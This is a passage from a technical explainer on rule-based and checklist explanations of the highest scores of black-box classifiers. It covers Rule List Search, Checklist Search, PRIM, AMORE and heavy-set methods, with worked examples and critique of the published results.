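The filter removes C, because A is larger and 0.95 is more than 1.1 × 0.85. It keeps B, which adds only five patients to A. A list of A and B covers 65 patients, so the dummy rule fills the other 35 places with ordinary cases, and the interpolated ABBR is below 0.8. A list of A and C would have reached 0.91. In a large pool, another rule might well cover the patients that C covers, but the filter can't ensure that such a rule is kept.

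The alternative is to judge whole lists. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) does this for a different problem, finding groups of people for whom a treatment works unusually well. Its algorithm varies the weight on group size to produce a series of rule sets, none of which beats another on every criterion. Rule List Search compares whole lists only in its next stage, after it has dropped C.

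### Swapping rules at random

The search starts with the M candidates that have the highest ABBR. This list is often poor because those rules tend to be small and may cover many of the same cases. At each of 500 steps, the algorithm replaces a random rule in the list with a random candidate and keeps the new list if its interpolated ABBR is better.

If the result is worse, the algorithm sometimes accepts it anyway. Otherwise the search could get stuck with a list that two swaps would improve but any single swap would harm. The technique, simulated annealing, borrows its name from the slow cooling of metal. The search accepts losses readily at first and becomes stricter as it goes on. In the version that Yao and colleagues use, the probability of accepting a worse list depends on the change in ABBR, the step number i, the total number of steps T = 500 and a constant K = 0.03:

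Probability of acceptance = exp(K × i × T × change in ABBR)

The change is negative for a worse list, so the probability falls as the loss or the step number grows:

| Step | Accepting a loss of 0.001 | Accepting a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 31 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.0006 | practically 0 |

These figures assume that K, i and T are multiplied together, which fits Yao and colleagues' statement that the algorithm takes only improving steps towards the end. They also write of the value of i "relative to T", which might suggest dividing i by T. With K = 0.03, however, dividing would mean accepting a loss of 0.01 more than 99.9% of the time even at the last step, so the search would move almost at random.

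On this reading, the search explores freely for only a few dozen steps, then accepts almost nothing but improvements and very small losses.

The final list may not be the best one. With five rules and 100 candidates, there are 500 possible single swaps from any list. Even if the list never changed, 500 random draws would cover only about 63% of them, so the search can end one swap away from a better list. The search also swaps whole rules without editing them, so it can't change "BMI above 29" in a candidate rule to "BMI above 31", even if that would work better.

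*Falling Rule Lists* (2014) gives some reason to think that simulated annealing can work well on problems of this kind. It tests the method on artificial data generated from a known ordered list, with a pool of 100 rules and 100 repetitions for each dataset size. The search recovered the true list with high probability. But it ran for 5,000 steps, ten times as many as Rule List Search, and each artificial rule covered a random quarter of the cases independently of the others. Real candidate rules share conditions and overlap, which makes good combinations harder to find.

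Yao and colleagues report that a run takes at most ten seconds, so an analyst can easily repeat the search from different random starts and keep the best list. If the runs produce very different lists with almost the same ABBR, treating any one of them as the model's own logic would be unwise. More searching may not raise the ABBR much, because the best lists already come close to the ceiling and short rules may be unable to reach it. The choice of candidate rules can matter more. When Yao and colleagues kept the search but replaced their candidates with rules built to match yes/no predictions, the final list's ABBR fell on all six datasets.

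Finally, the algorithm deletes every rule after the one that takes the support past the target. These rules have no effect on the interpolated ABBR. For example, if the target is 0.1 and the rules add 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 in that order, it deletes the third rule, which leaves a list with a support of 0.11.

### The diabetes rules

The candidates for the paper's diabetes dataset show what longer rules gain and what they cost. These are the rules with the highest ABBR at each maximum length, with optimality ratios calculated from the published figures:

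| L | Rule | Support | ABBR | Optimality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Heart disease and high cholesterol | 0.07 | 0.902 | 0.86 |
| 3 | Difficulty walking, high cholesterol and BMI above 29 | 0.05 | 0.943 | 0.93 |
| 4 | BMI above 29, general health below 3, high blood pressure and heart disease | 0.03 | 0.964 | 0.96 |

The optimality ratio rises along with the ABBR, so the longer rules are better at picking out top cases for their size. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model gives very high scores to people with several risk factors, and that a rule with only two conditions can't isolate them.

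None of these rules covers a tenth of the patients, so an explanation of the top tenth needs several. With up to three rules of up to four conditions, Yao and colleagues obtained this list:

- High blood pressure, high cholesterol, BMI above 29.5 and a general health condition with a cut-off of 3
- High blood pressure, high cholesterol, BMI above 27.5 and difficulty walking
- High blood pressure, heart disease, BMI above 28 and a general health condition with a cut-off of 27.5

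The list has a support of 0.110 and an ABBR of 0.927, where the maximum possible ABBR at that support is 0.945. It covers more patients than the best two-condition rule and still has a higher average rank.

The general health cut-off of 27.5 is probably a misprint, since the other rules cut this feature at 3 and 27.5 looks more like a BMI. The paper also doesn't explain which end of the scale means poor health. If 1 means excellent and 5 means poor, as in many health surveys, then "general health below 3" would select healthy people, and the inequality is probably reversed. Readers can't safely interpret even a short rule without knowing how the dataset codes its features.

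All three rules require high blood pressure and a BMI in the upper twenties or more, and two also require high cholesterol, so they describe variations on one kind of patient. None of them covers anyone with normal blood pressure, however high the model scores them.

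## Checklists, and how both forms performed on six datasets

A checklist is more forgiving than these three rules, because a patient can fail one condition and still qualify. Yao and colleagues also give a checklist for the diabetes data, which covers anyone who meets at least four of these five conditions:

- Heart disease
- BMI of at least 32
- High cholesterol
- High blood pressure
- A general health condition with a cut-off of 3

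It has a support of 0.104 and an ABBR of 0.929, while the rule list has 0.110 and 0.927. It includes patients with normal blood pressure as long as they meet the other four conditions. (In the published figure this checklist ends with a prediction about income and the income checklist ends with one about diabetes, so the two last lines have evidently changed places.)

### How Checklist Search works

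The user chooses the target support s and the number of conditions K. The algorithm, Checklist Search, resembles Rule List Search but works with single conditions:

1. Make the conditions. Each value of a categorical feature gives one condition. For a numeric feature, four cut-offs divide the cases into fifths, and each cut-off gives two conditions, one for values at or above it and one for values at or below it.
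2. Keep the conditions with a support between 0.02 and 0.98 and an ABBR of at least 0.5.
3. Start with the K conditions that have the highest ABBR, and choose the threshold t that gives the best interpolated ABBR at the target support.
4. Swap a random condition for another from the pool, choose the best t again, and accept or reject the result by simulated annealing. Repeat this 500 times.

The ABBR filter mostly determines whether each numeric condition selects values above or below its cut-off. For example, the patients above and below a BMI cut-off together make up the whole dataset, which has an ABBR of about 0.5. If one group's ABBR is above 0.5, the other's must be below, so the filter keeps about half of the numeric conditions. With 20 numeric features, about 80 of the 160 conditions would remain, enough for 24 million checklists of five.

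The checklist from the ten-patient example (age above 60, BMI above 30, high blood pressure and exercise below 20) shows why t has to change along with the conditions:

| t | Ranks covered | Support | ABBR | Highest possible ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 and 10 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 6, 9 and 10 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 to 10 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

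Lowering t by one can double the support. If a swap replaced a rare condition with a common one while t stayed the same, the group could grow far past the target size, and the search would reject a good condition only because the group was too large.

Yao and colleagues define the interpolated ABBR for rules in a fixed order, but they don't explain how to order the cases that a checklist covers. A natural choice is to take the cases that meet the most conditions first. Hanselle, Heid and colleagues (2024) rank cases similarly in *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning*. Their method adds features one at a time, gives each a small whole number of points and estimates a probability for every total. Each new feature splits groups of tied cases, and the user can stop once the top or bottom cases are separated from the rest.

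Cutting features into fifths is simple but coarse. The rarest condition on a numeric feature still covers about 20% of the cases, and the cut-offs don't depend on the model's scores. Some evidence from prediction suggests that the position of the cut matters. In *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021) compared cutting every feature at its median with letting their algorithm choose among the same four cut-offs that Checklist Search uses. Letting the algorithm choose reduced the error on new data in five of seven clinical tasks. In one of the five, diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the error fell from 17.1% to 0.5%. Finer cuts might therefore improve Checklist Search, although they would also make it easier to fit chance patterns in the data.

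### Many rules in a short form

A checklist that requires t of K conditions is equivalent to a set of rules, one for each way of choosing t conditions from K. The diabetes checklist is equivalent to five rules of four conditions each. With K = 7 and t = 5, each rule leaves out two of the seven conditions, so there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 rules. The paper gives 14, which is an error. Written out, the 21 rules would contain 105 conditions, while the longest rule lists in the experiment contain 20.

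Checklists are much older than the paper by Yao and colleagues, who call them novel. Zhang and colleagues trace one-point-per-condition scoring to Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of parole, and they note that early machine learning researchers used such rules to explain neural networks. Yao and colleagues' contribution is to search for a checklist that covers the top of a ranking.

Zhang and colleagues also built a checklist to imitate a standard questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder, which has 20 questions and a fixed scoring method. Their checklist of eight conditions with t = 4 gave the same provisional diagnosis as the questionnaire for 90.9% of new patients. This task is similar to explaining a black box because the checklist had to match the questionnaire's output rather than an independent diagnosis.

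A checklist cannot replace every rule list, however. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that scoring systems, which add up points for each feature, deliberately leave out interactions between features. In the earlier fraud example, the model gives high scores when the card is foreign and the address domestic, or the reverse. Two rules describe this exactly, but no checklist of separate conditions on card and address can. Under any such checklist, the two mismatched kinds of payment together earn as many points as the two matched kinds, so the mismatched kinds can't both reach t while both matched kinds fall short.

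### Equal weights, and a way around them

Yao and colleagues see the equal weighting of conditions as the main disadvantage of checklists. They describe a checklist with four conditions and t = 3, which is equivalent to four rules of three conditions each. If one condition is crucial, the three rules that contain it pick out high-scoring cases. The fourth rule may cover much lower-ranked cases, but the checklist has to include it.

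This happens among the ten patients. The three rules that contain "BMI above 30" each cover only the patients ranked 9 and 10. The fourth rule, which uses age, blood pressure and exercise, also covers the patient ranked 6, whose BMI is 27. The patient ranked 8 has a BMI of 37 but gets one point for it, the same as someone with a BMI of 31, and misses the threshold.

Many medical scores solve this with unequal points. In the CHADS2 score for stroke risk, for example, a previous stroke counts for two points and four other risk factors count for one each (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026, *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*).

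A checklist can get a similar effect by using one feature twice. The paper's example for the FICO data, which record whether homeowners repaid a line of credit, covers applicants who meet at least four of five conditions. Two of these are cut-offs of 63 and 53 on the same feature, an external risk estimate. The others concern trades with a balance, the average number of months in the file and the total number of trades. Its support is 0.095 and its ABBR is 0.921. Assuming that a low estimate means a risky applicant, so that both cut-offs are upper limits, anyone who meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one:

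| External risk estimate | Points from the estimate | Other conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 63 | 0 | Cannot qualify, as only three remain |
| Above 53, up to 63 | 1 | All three |
| 53 or below | 2 | Any two |

The estimate is therefore the only required feature, and a very low estimate makes up for failing one of the other conditions. This is not obvious from the list, which appears to treat all five conditions alike.

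Nested conditions can also make a feature sufficient by itself. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a checklist with t = 2 for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis. One condition is lung function of at most 50% of the predicted value, and another is lung function of at most 30%. A patient at 25% meets both and counts as high-risk whatever the other answers are.

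With four cut-offs, a feature in Checklist Search can earn up to four points, but each point uses one of the K places. Zhang and colleagues allow only one cut-off per feature, which rules out this weighting. Shiina and colleagues instead limit the number of questions, so several cut-offs on age count as one question. By that measure, the FICO checklist has length four, because its user needs four facts about each applicant.

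Some evidence suggests that equal weights reduce performance only slightly. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite older research in which equal weights often did about as well as optimal ones. On eight hospital prediction tasks, they also measured how often each method ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it. The average was 0.71 for their checklists, 0.73 for decision trees and 0.62 for checklists built with Zhang and colleagues' method. Both kinds of checklist use equal weights, but their averages differ by 0.09, while the better one is only 0.02 below decision trees. This suggests that the choice of conditions matters more than the weights. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues use a language model to propose conditions that simple cut-offs can't express, including ratios and changes over time.

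Equal weights become more of a problem when a list contains weak conditions. Hanselle and colleagues tested scoring lists on 1,199 patients with chest pain and found that decisions improved up to the fifth feature, then became slightly worse. Logistic regression, which can give a feature a tiny weight, did not get worse. They suggest that leaving out a weak feature may be better than giving it nearly the same influence as a strong one. Checklist Search always returns exactly K conditions, so a user who sets K too high may force it to include weak ones.

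The paper's income checklist may be an example. It requires all five of its conditions, so it is a single rule. One condition is that the person is a husband, which makes another condition, that the person is married, redundant. A third is that the person's type of employer is not missing from the data. These conditions do no harm when t equals K, but they make the explanation longer without making it more informative.

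### The six datasets

Yao and colleagues trained random forests of 500 trees as the black boxes and tested both algorithms' explanations on held-out data, with 100 train/test splits. They tried rule lists with M of 3 or 5 and L of 2, 3 or 4, and checklists with K of 5 or 7, at target supports of 0.1 and 0.2. Across the six datasets and both supports, the best rule lists averaged an optimality ratio of 0.926 and the best checklists averaged 0.923.

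At a support of 0.1, the difference between those averages is about 0.001 in ABBR, or 40 places in a ranking of 30,000 cases. The best rule lists were always the largest, with up to five rules of four conditions, while checklists did nearly as well with seven conditions or fewer.

The averages hide differences between datasets. The paper gives the ABBR of rule lists for each dataset in a separate comparison with other candidate rules. It doesn't state the target support there, but five of the six values are above 0.90, the ceiling for a support of 0.2, so the optimality ratios below assume 0.1:

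| Predicted outcome | Cases | Features | ABBR | Optimality ratio | ABBR with other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 30,000 | 14 | 0.941 | 0.98 | 0.697 |
| Schizophrenia | 12,380 | 54 | 0.935 | 0.97 | 0.903 |
| Diabetes | 30,000 | 21 | 0.933 | 0.96 | 0.912 |
| Loan default (FICO) | 10,459 | 23 | 0.913 | 0.92 | 0.862 |
| Reoffending | 25,835 | 48 | 0.910 | 0.91 | 0.886 |
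| Hospital readmission | 30,000 | 47 | 0.880 | 0.84 | 0.861 |

Short rules describe the income model's highest scores almost perfectly but miss about a sixth of the possible gain for the readmission model. The paper's printed rule list for readmission does worse, with an ABBR of 0.83 at a support of 0.08, against a ceiling of 0.96. Anyone explaining a new model should therefore measure how well the rules perform on that model rather than expect the average result.

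The "other candidates" are rules that agree perfectly with the model's yes/no predictions at a threshold of 0.5, built with a method by Rudin and Shaposhnik. Yao and colleagues attribute the lower ABBR to the way such rules do not account for confidence. That is plausible, but they also required a support of at least 0.1 for these rules, compared with 0.02 in their own method. At a target of 0.1, a single rule would therefore fill the list, with no need to combine it with others.

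They also tried a threshold of 0.9 but got no results in a reasonable time. Here too, if fewer than 10% of cases score above 0.9, no rule that meets the minimum support of 0.1 can cover only such cases, whatever the search method.

### Longer rules, longer lists and larger tails

The optimality ratio generally rose with both L and M. Going from three rules to five helped more at a support of 0.2 than at 0.1, because with only three rules, each must cover more cases when the tail is larger. The effect of L is harder to interpret because rules of two conditions came from WizWhy's exhaustive search, while longer rules came from regression trees. The step from L = 2 to L = 3 therefore changed both the source of the rules and their length, and only the step from L = 3 to L = 4 isolates the effect of length.

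Checklists tended to do slightly worse than rule lists at a support of 0.1, but they sometimes matched or beat them at 0.2. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the five-rule limit on rule lists. A small tail needs only a few precise rules, which a rule list can choose freely, while a larger tail needs more rules than the list may contain. A checklist avoids the limit because it represents many rules at once. This explanation fits the results, but a direct test would compare checklists with rule lists of ten or more rules to see whether the checklists' advantage disappears.

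### How close to optimal is 7.4%?

The 7.4% in the paper's abstract is how far the best rule lists' gain over a random group falls short of the maximum possible gain. Their ABBR is only 3% to 4% below its maximum, at about 0.917 against 0.95 for a support of 0.1 and 0.870 against 0.90 for a support of 0.2.

That sounds better, but it doesn't show how many of the covered cases are in the top tenth. Two invented groups, each with a support of 0.1 and an ABBR of 0.917, show how much this can vary. In the first, 93% of the cases are a random sample of the top tenth and the rest are a random sample of everyone else. In the second, the cases are spread evenly over the top sixth of the ranking, so only 60% are in the top tenth. For a hospital with places for exactly 10% of its patients, the first group would be a much better description of whom the model selects.

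The ceiling also applies to any set of cases, including sets that no short rule list could pick out. Part of the 7.4% gap may come from the search missing better lists, and part from the limits of short rules. The experiment can't separate these two causes because nobody has worked out the best short list for each dataset. If the search already finds the best lists, only longer explanations could close the gap.

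Zhang and colleagues show how to find out, at least for checklists. They use integer programming, an exact optimisation method that also produces a lower bound on the error of every checklist the user allows. If the bound equals the error of the best checklist found so far, no allowed checklist can do better. With a one-hour limit and a choice of cut-offs, this happened for only one of their seven tasks. For a heart disease dataset, the best checklist found had a training error of 13.6% and the bound was 6.2%, so a much better one might exist. Their method minimises classification errors, so it would need a new objective to bound the ABBR.

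### Forests, trees and readability

All the black boxes in the experiment were random forests, so the figures of 0.926 and 0.923 may not carry over to other kinds of model. The trees in a forest split cases with conditions on single features, as rules do, and the longer candidate rules also came from trees. A neural network can respond to smooth combinations of many features, which short rules may approximate less well. It is slightly reassuring that checklists did almost as well, since their conditions come from fixed cut-offs and not from trees, but they were also tested only on forests.

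Yao and colleagues also judged how easy an explanation is to understand by counting its rules and conditions, without asking anyone to read it. They printed no examples for schizophrenia because the gene names would mean little to readers, even though the rule lists for that dataset were among the best by ABBR. Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan (2024), in *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming*, met a similar problem when they extended checklists to images, time series and clinical notes. They used neural networks to turn these data into yes/no conditions, and they warn that it can be unclear what these conditions mean. Even a short checklist of five conditions is usable only if a doctor can recognise each condition in a patient.

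## Searching directly for a single extreme region

Rule List Search and Checklist Search build a description of the top scores from several conditions or rules. Another family of methods looks for one good rule at a time and chooses the cut-offs during the search. If every condition sets a limit on a numerical feature, the rule marks out a box. With two features, such as age and BMI, the box is a rectangle on a plot of one against the other. The search tries to place the box's sides so that the scores inside are as high as possible.

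### Peeling off the low scores

Friedman and Fisher introduced the patient rule induction method (PRIM) in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999). They wanted to find regions where some output is much larger or smaller than its average, and to describe those regions with simple statements about the inputs. PRIM starts with a box that contains every case and then repeats three steps:

1. For each feature, consider removing a thin slice of cases with the lowest values, or one with the highest values.
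2. Remove the slice that leaves the highest mean output among the remaining cases.
3. Shrink the box to fit those cases, and stop if too few are left.

In an example with the ten diabetes patients, the output is the patient's rank, the search uses only age and BMI, and each slice contains one patient. The mean rank starts at 5.5.

| Peel | Slice removed | Rank removed | Mean rank of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
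| 1 | Lowest BMI (22) | 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | Lowest BMI (24) | 2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | Lowest age (35) | 3 | 7.0 |
| 4 | Lowest BMI (26) | 4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | Lowest age (41) | 5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | Lowest BMI (27) | 6 | 8.5 |
| 7 | Lowest age (44) | 7 | 9.0 |

The remaining patients, who are at least 55 years old and have a BMI of at least 33, are exactly the upper 30% tail. Peeling rarely isolates the tail this neatly in real data, but the example shows why the method alternates between features. At the third peel, the patient with the lowest BMI had rank 4 and the youngest had rank 3, so cutting on age was better.

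The "patient" in PRIM's name refers to the thin slices it removes. If each peel removes 5% of the remaining cases, PRIM needs 45 peels to reach a tenth of the original number, while a tree that halves the cases at every split needs only four splits. The regression tree in the earlier example removed six of the ten patients with its first split. Removing a thin slice does less damage if it is a mistake, and it leaves more cases for choosing the next one.

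Thin slices can also help with features that matter only in combination, which a regression tree can fail to detect. Suppose a model gives high scores when two independent measurements are both above their medians or both below. Every slice then contains half high scores and half low ones, so no first peel raises the mean. PRIM still makes one, for instance by removing the 5% of cases with the lowest values of the first measurement. Among the remaining cases, the slice with the lowest values of the second measurement has only 47% high scores, so PRIM removes that slice next. Further peels move the box towards the corner where both measurements are high. The box misses the opposite corner, so the analyst would have to set aside the cases already covered and search again.

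Peeling can still remove cases that belong in the final box. Suppose an early peel drops everyone under 45, because most of them score low, and later peels restrict the box to people with a BMI of at least 33. The early peel would also have removed a 40-year-old with a BMI of 41 and a very high score. A second phase, called pasting, tries to repair this by moving the sides of the box outwards as long as the mean score inside doesn't fall. Lowering the age limit to 40 would now bring back this person without the people of the same age whose BMI is below 33.

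PRIM produces a series of nested boxes, so the analyst has to choose among them. *Using prim for bump hunting* (Duong, 2024) applies it to crime rates in 506 towns around Boston, using air pollution and the number of rooms per dwelling as features. One box has a mean crime rate of 7.26, twice the overall mean of 3.61, but it contains 48% of the towns. That is far too large to count as a tail, though the group may be useful for planning services. An analyst who wants the top tenth should pick the box with a support close to 0.1 and compare its ABBR with the ceiling of 0.95.

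### From extreme outcomes to extreme outputs of a model

PRIM began as a way to analyse data rather than models. LeBlanc, Moon and Kooperberg's *Extreme regression* (2006), another precursor of this kind, describes people with extreme outcomes. The same search can also describe extreme predictions because it needs only a table of features and one number per case, which can be an outcome or a classifier's score.

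Scenario discovery comes closer to explaining a black box. Its users want to know which conditions lead a computer simulation to a result of interest, such as instability in a model of an electrical grid. They usually run the simulation on many random combinations of inputs, label the interesting results 1 and the others 0, and run PRIM on the labelled data. They judge a box by its density, the share of its points labelled 1, and its coverage, the share of all points labelled 1 that it contains. If the label marks the top tenth of a classifier's scores, density is tail precision and coverage is tail recall.

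PRIM does badly with few points, which is a problem when simulations are slow. In *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) propose training a random forest on the available simulations, using it to label a large number of new, randomly drawn points, and running PRIM on those new points.

It may seem odd that this helps, since the forest has seen no more simulations than PRIM would have. The reason is that PRIM bases each peel on the mean of a very small slice. With N simulations and slices of size α, the slice considered after j peels contains about

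n = α × (1 − α)^j × N

points. With 400 simulations and slices of 5%, that is 20 points at the first peel but only seven after 20 peels. If the true share of interesting results in a slice is μ, the expected squared error of the estimate is μ(1 − μ)/n. For μ = 0.3 and seven points this comes to 0.03, or a typical error of 0.17, which is easily enough to make PRIM cut on the wrong side.

The forest can label as many points as the analyst likes, so the error from small samples almost disappears, leaving the forest's own error in estimating the slice's mean. Arzamasov and Böhm conclude that their method should do better whenever the forest's expected squared error is below μ(1 − μ)/n for most of the slices that PRIM considers. In the example, this means the forest's estimate only has to be within about 0.17 of the true value, typically.

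They also prove that, for the same number of points, labels between 0 and 1 never give a more variable estimate than yes/no labels with the same mean. Ten cases that each score 0.3 always have a mean of 0.3, but if each case instead gets a yes with probability 0.3, the share of yeses varies from one set of ten to the next. This is a statistical reason to search a classifier's scores directly rather than its yes/no predictions.

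In tests on electrical grid simulations and 32 mathematical functions, the extra step reduced the number of simulations needed by 75% on average. The 2021 version of the paper, *REDS*, reports a reduction of 50% to 75%, depending on the measure of quality.

An analyst explaining a classifier can use the classifier itself in place of the forest. It can score new cases with very little computation, so the analyst could generate a million of them and avoid small slices altogether. But scenario discovery draws its new points from a uniform distribution, because its users don't know how likely each condition is. Uniformly random patients would include many implausible ones, such as a 25-year-old with heart disease and difficulty walking. A box that covers a tenth of these patients might cover a much smaller share of real patients, or almost none. Generated cases can help place the sides of a box,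 but the analyst should calculate its support and ABBR from real cases.

### Growing a rule outwards from peaks

Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024) present AMORE (Automatic and Model-agnostic Regional Rule Extraction) in *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction*. They argue that methods which explain a whole model sacrifice accuracy on rare groups, such as patients with a disease, for accuracy on everyone else. AMORE starts from a narrow range of values and grows outwards, whereas PRIM starts with everyone and cuts inwards.

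The user names a target group and AMORE looks for the rule that maximises

Pr(case is in the target group | case satisfies the rule)

with at most a set number of features and at least a set number of covered cases. Chen and colleagues use "rule" for a limit on one feature and "rule set" for several of them joined by AND, which are a condition and a rule in the terms used here. If the target group is everyone with a yes from the model, the probability is the rule's consistency. They also say that the target can be a quantile of a continuous output, in which case it would be tail precision. All their experiments use predicted classes, however, with a threshold of 0.457 in the diabetes task.

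When there are many features, AMORE first selects a few with integrated gradients. This technique compares a typical case, such as the centre of a class, with another case. It moves in a straight line from one to the other and measures how steeply the model's output responds to each feature on the way:

Contribution of a feature = (difference in the feature) × (average slope of the output along the line)

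Chen and colleagues divide each contribution by the total change in the output and ignore its sign. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and BMI contributes 0.36 to that rise, its importance is 0.36/0.6, or 60%.

AMORE repeats this comparison for many pairs of cases, and raises a cut-off on importance until only one feature still exceeds it in at least 99% of the comparisons. Each comparison yields a list of the features above the cut-off. The FP-Growth algorithm, which solves the same problem as Apriori, finds sets of features that often appear together in these lists, and AMORE keeps the largest set.

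Integrated gradients require access to the model's gradients, so this step doesn't treat the model as a black box. For models without gradients, Chen and colleagues suggest SHAP values or a similar measure instead. The step is optional, but unlike a search of scores alone, it favours features that change the model's output, so it should be less likely to pick a feature that merely accompanies high scores.

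AMORE then divides each numerical feature into bins and calculates a ratio for each bin, which shows how much more common the target group is there than among all the cases under consideration. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are in the target group:

| BMI | Patients | In the target group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 300 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 25 to 30 | 350 | 21 | 0.6 |
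| 30 to 35 | 200 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 35 to 40 | 100 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Above 40 | 50 | 18 | 3.6 |

The peak is the bin above 40. Suppose the rule must cover at least 120 patients. The peak has only 50, so AMORE adds the neighbouring bin, which brings the total to 150 patients and the ratio to 2.9. After that, it adds a neighbouring bin only if its ratio is higher than the current one. The next bin has a ratio of 1.5, so AMORE stops and the condition is "BMI above 35". AMORE repeats the process with other features among the patients who meet this condition, and ignores any condition with a ratio of 1 or less.

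A feature can have more than one peak, for example if both very thin and very heavy patients are at risk. AMORE grows an interval from each peak and keeps up to three candidates at every step, because the highest peak doesn't always lead to the best rule. Still, Chen and colleagues claim that choosing features one at a time finds the best rule only when the features are independent, which is rare in medical data.

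### How AMORE compares with decision trees

Chen and colleagues define a measure called fitness to choose among rules. It is the number of covered cases in the target group minus the number outside it, divided by the size of the target group. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule scores above 0 only if more than half the cases it covers are in the target group. "BMI above 35" covers 43 patients in the group and 107 outside it, so its fitness is −0.64, even though target-group patients are almost three times as common among the patients it covers as among all patients.

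The comparison covers six targets from five tasks. The share of the target group that each rule covers, which is its recall, follows from the published figures. Each cell gives AMORE's result first and the decision tree's second:

| Target | Consistency | Recall | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.993 / 0.515 | 20% / 56% | 0.202 / 0.033 |
| Sepsis | 0.860 / 0.846 | 24% / 23% | 0.205 / 0.190 |
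| Toxicity, androgen receptor | 0.801 / 0.874 | 31% / 27% | 0.235 / 0.227 |
| Toxicity, aryl hydrocarbon receptor | 0.898 / 0.810 | 28% / 29% | 0.247 / 0.223 |
| Handwritten digit 7 | 0.900 / 0.891 | 77% / 78% | 0.682 / 0.687 |
| Normal brain scan | 0.934 / 0.934 | 92% / 84% | 0.853 / 0.778 |

AMORE has the higher fitness in five of the six, but most of the differences are small. The large difference is for diabetes, where both methods could use only one condition and both chose a limit on HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months. AMORE set the limit at 6.64 and the tree set it at 6.35. AMORE's rule is almost never wrong but leaves out four fifths of the patients whom the model predicts to have diabetes. The tree's rule finds more than half of them but is wrong nearly half the time. Which rule is better depends on the use, but the fitness score ranks them by having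 each wrong case cancel one right case.

There are two other reasons for caution. Chen and colleagues calculate these measures on the training cases, so the figures don't show how well the rules would work on new ones. They also use decision trees as the only baseline. They write that they could find no other model-agnostic method that handles numerical features without fixed cut-offs, but PRIM fits that description.

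The sepsis rule covers intensive care patients for whom staff had recorded heart rate in at least 34 hours by hour 45 and temperature in at least 34 hours by hour 38. Neither condition depends on the values recorded. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on how often staff check a patient, which probably reflects how worried they already are. A hospital would want to know this before using the model as an early warning.

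### Giving every case a weight

Malioutov, Dash and Wei (2023) generalize the search in *Heavy Sets with Applications to Interpretable Machine Learning Diagnostics*. They give every case a positive or negative weight and look for the rule whose covered cases have the largest total or average weight. If the weights are a model's errors, the rule shows where the model does badly, and if they are the differences between two models' predictions, it shows where the models disagree.

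Malioutov and colleagues don't use ranks as weights, but it is easy to do so. Give each case the weight rank/N − 0.5, which is positive in the upper half of the ranking and negative in the lower half. A rule with support s covers s × N cases, and the mean of rank/N over those cases is the ABBR. The total weight is therefore

Total = N × s × (ABBR − 0.5)

Among rules with the same support, the one with the largest total weight also has the highest ABBR, so an analyst can use any method for finding heavy sets to search for rules by ABBR. To search for the lowest scores, the analyst reverses the sign of every weight.

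The support has to be fixed or limited. A rule that covers exactly the top tenth has an ABBR of 0.95 and a total of 0.045 × N. Without a limit, it would lose to a mediocre rule that covers half the cases with an ABBR of 0.60, which has a total of 0.050 × N. Malioutov and colleagues limit the size by subtracting a penalty from every weight. With a penalty of 0.4, only cases in the top tenth still have positive weights, so covering any other case lowers the total. Their algorithm tries different penalties until the rule is small enough. Some sizes can't be reached with any penalty, so the result may be smaller than the user wanted.

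For small datasets, integer programming finds the best rule exactly. The program has one yes/no variable for each possible condition, indicating whether the rule uses it, and one for each case, indicating whether the rule covers it. One constraint prevents the rule from covering a case that fails any condition it uses. A second requires the rule to cover every case that meets all of its conditions. Without the second constraint, the program could inflate the total by leaving out cases with negative weights that satisfy the rule. A version that maximizes the average instead of the total also requires a minimum support.

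The exact method took between several minutes and half an hour for 1,500 cases and ten features, and Malioutov and colleagues recommend it only for up to a few thousand cases. For larger datasets, they use a shortcut that handles one feature at a time. It sorts the cases by that feature, then finds the unbroken run with the largest total weight in a single pass. During the pass, it adds up the weights, restarts from zero whenever the sum becomes negative, and records the highest sum so far.

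In order of BMI, the ten patients' weights are −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2 (the combined weight of the two patients with a BMI of 31), 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The running sum last falls below zero at a BMI of 31, restarts from zero and climbs to 1.4, so the best condition on BMI is "BMI at least 32". Age alone reaches only 1.2, so the shortcut starts with BMI. The four patients who meet the BMI condition all have positive weights, so adding a condition on age can't increase the total, and the search stops.

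However, the rule "BMI at least 27 and age at least 44" is better, with a total of 1.5. It covers the patients ranked 6 to 10, who include everyone with a positive weight and nobody with a negative one, so no rule can have a higher total. The shortcut misses this rule because a BMI limit of 27 looks worse than 32 until the age condition has removed two younger patients. The exact method would find it, and PRIM reaches the same box after five peels.

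### What the experiments with heavy sets found

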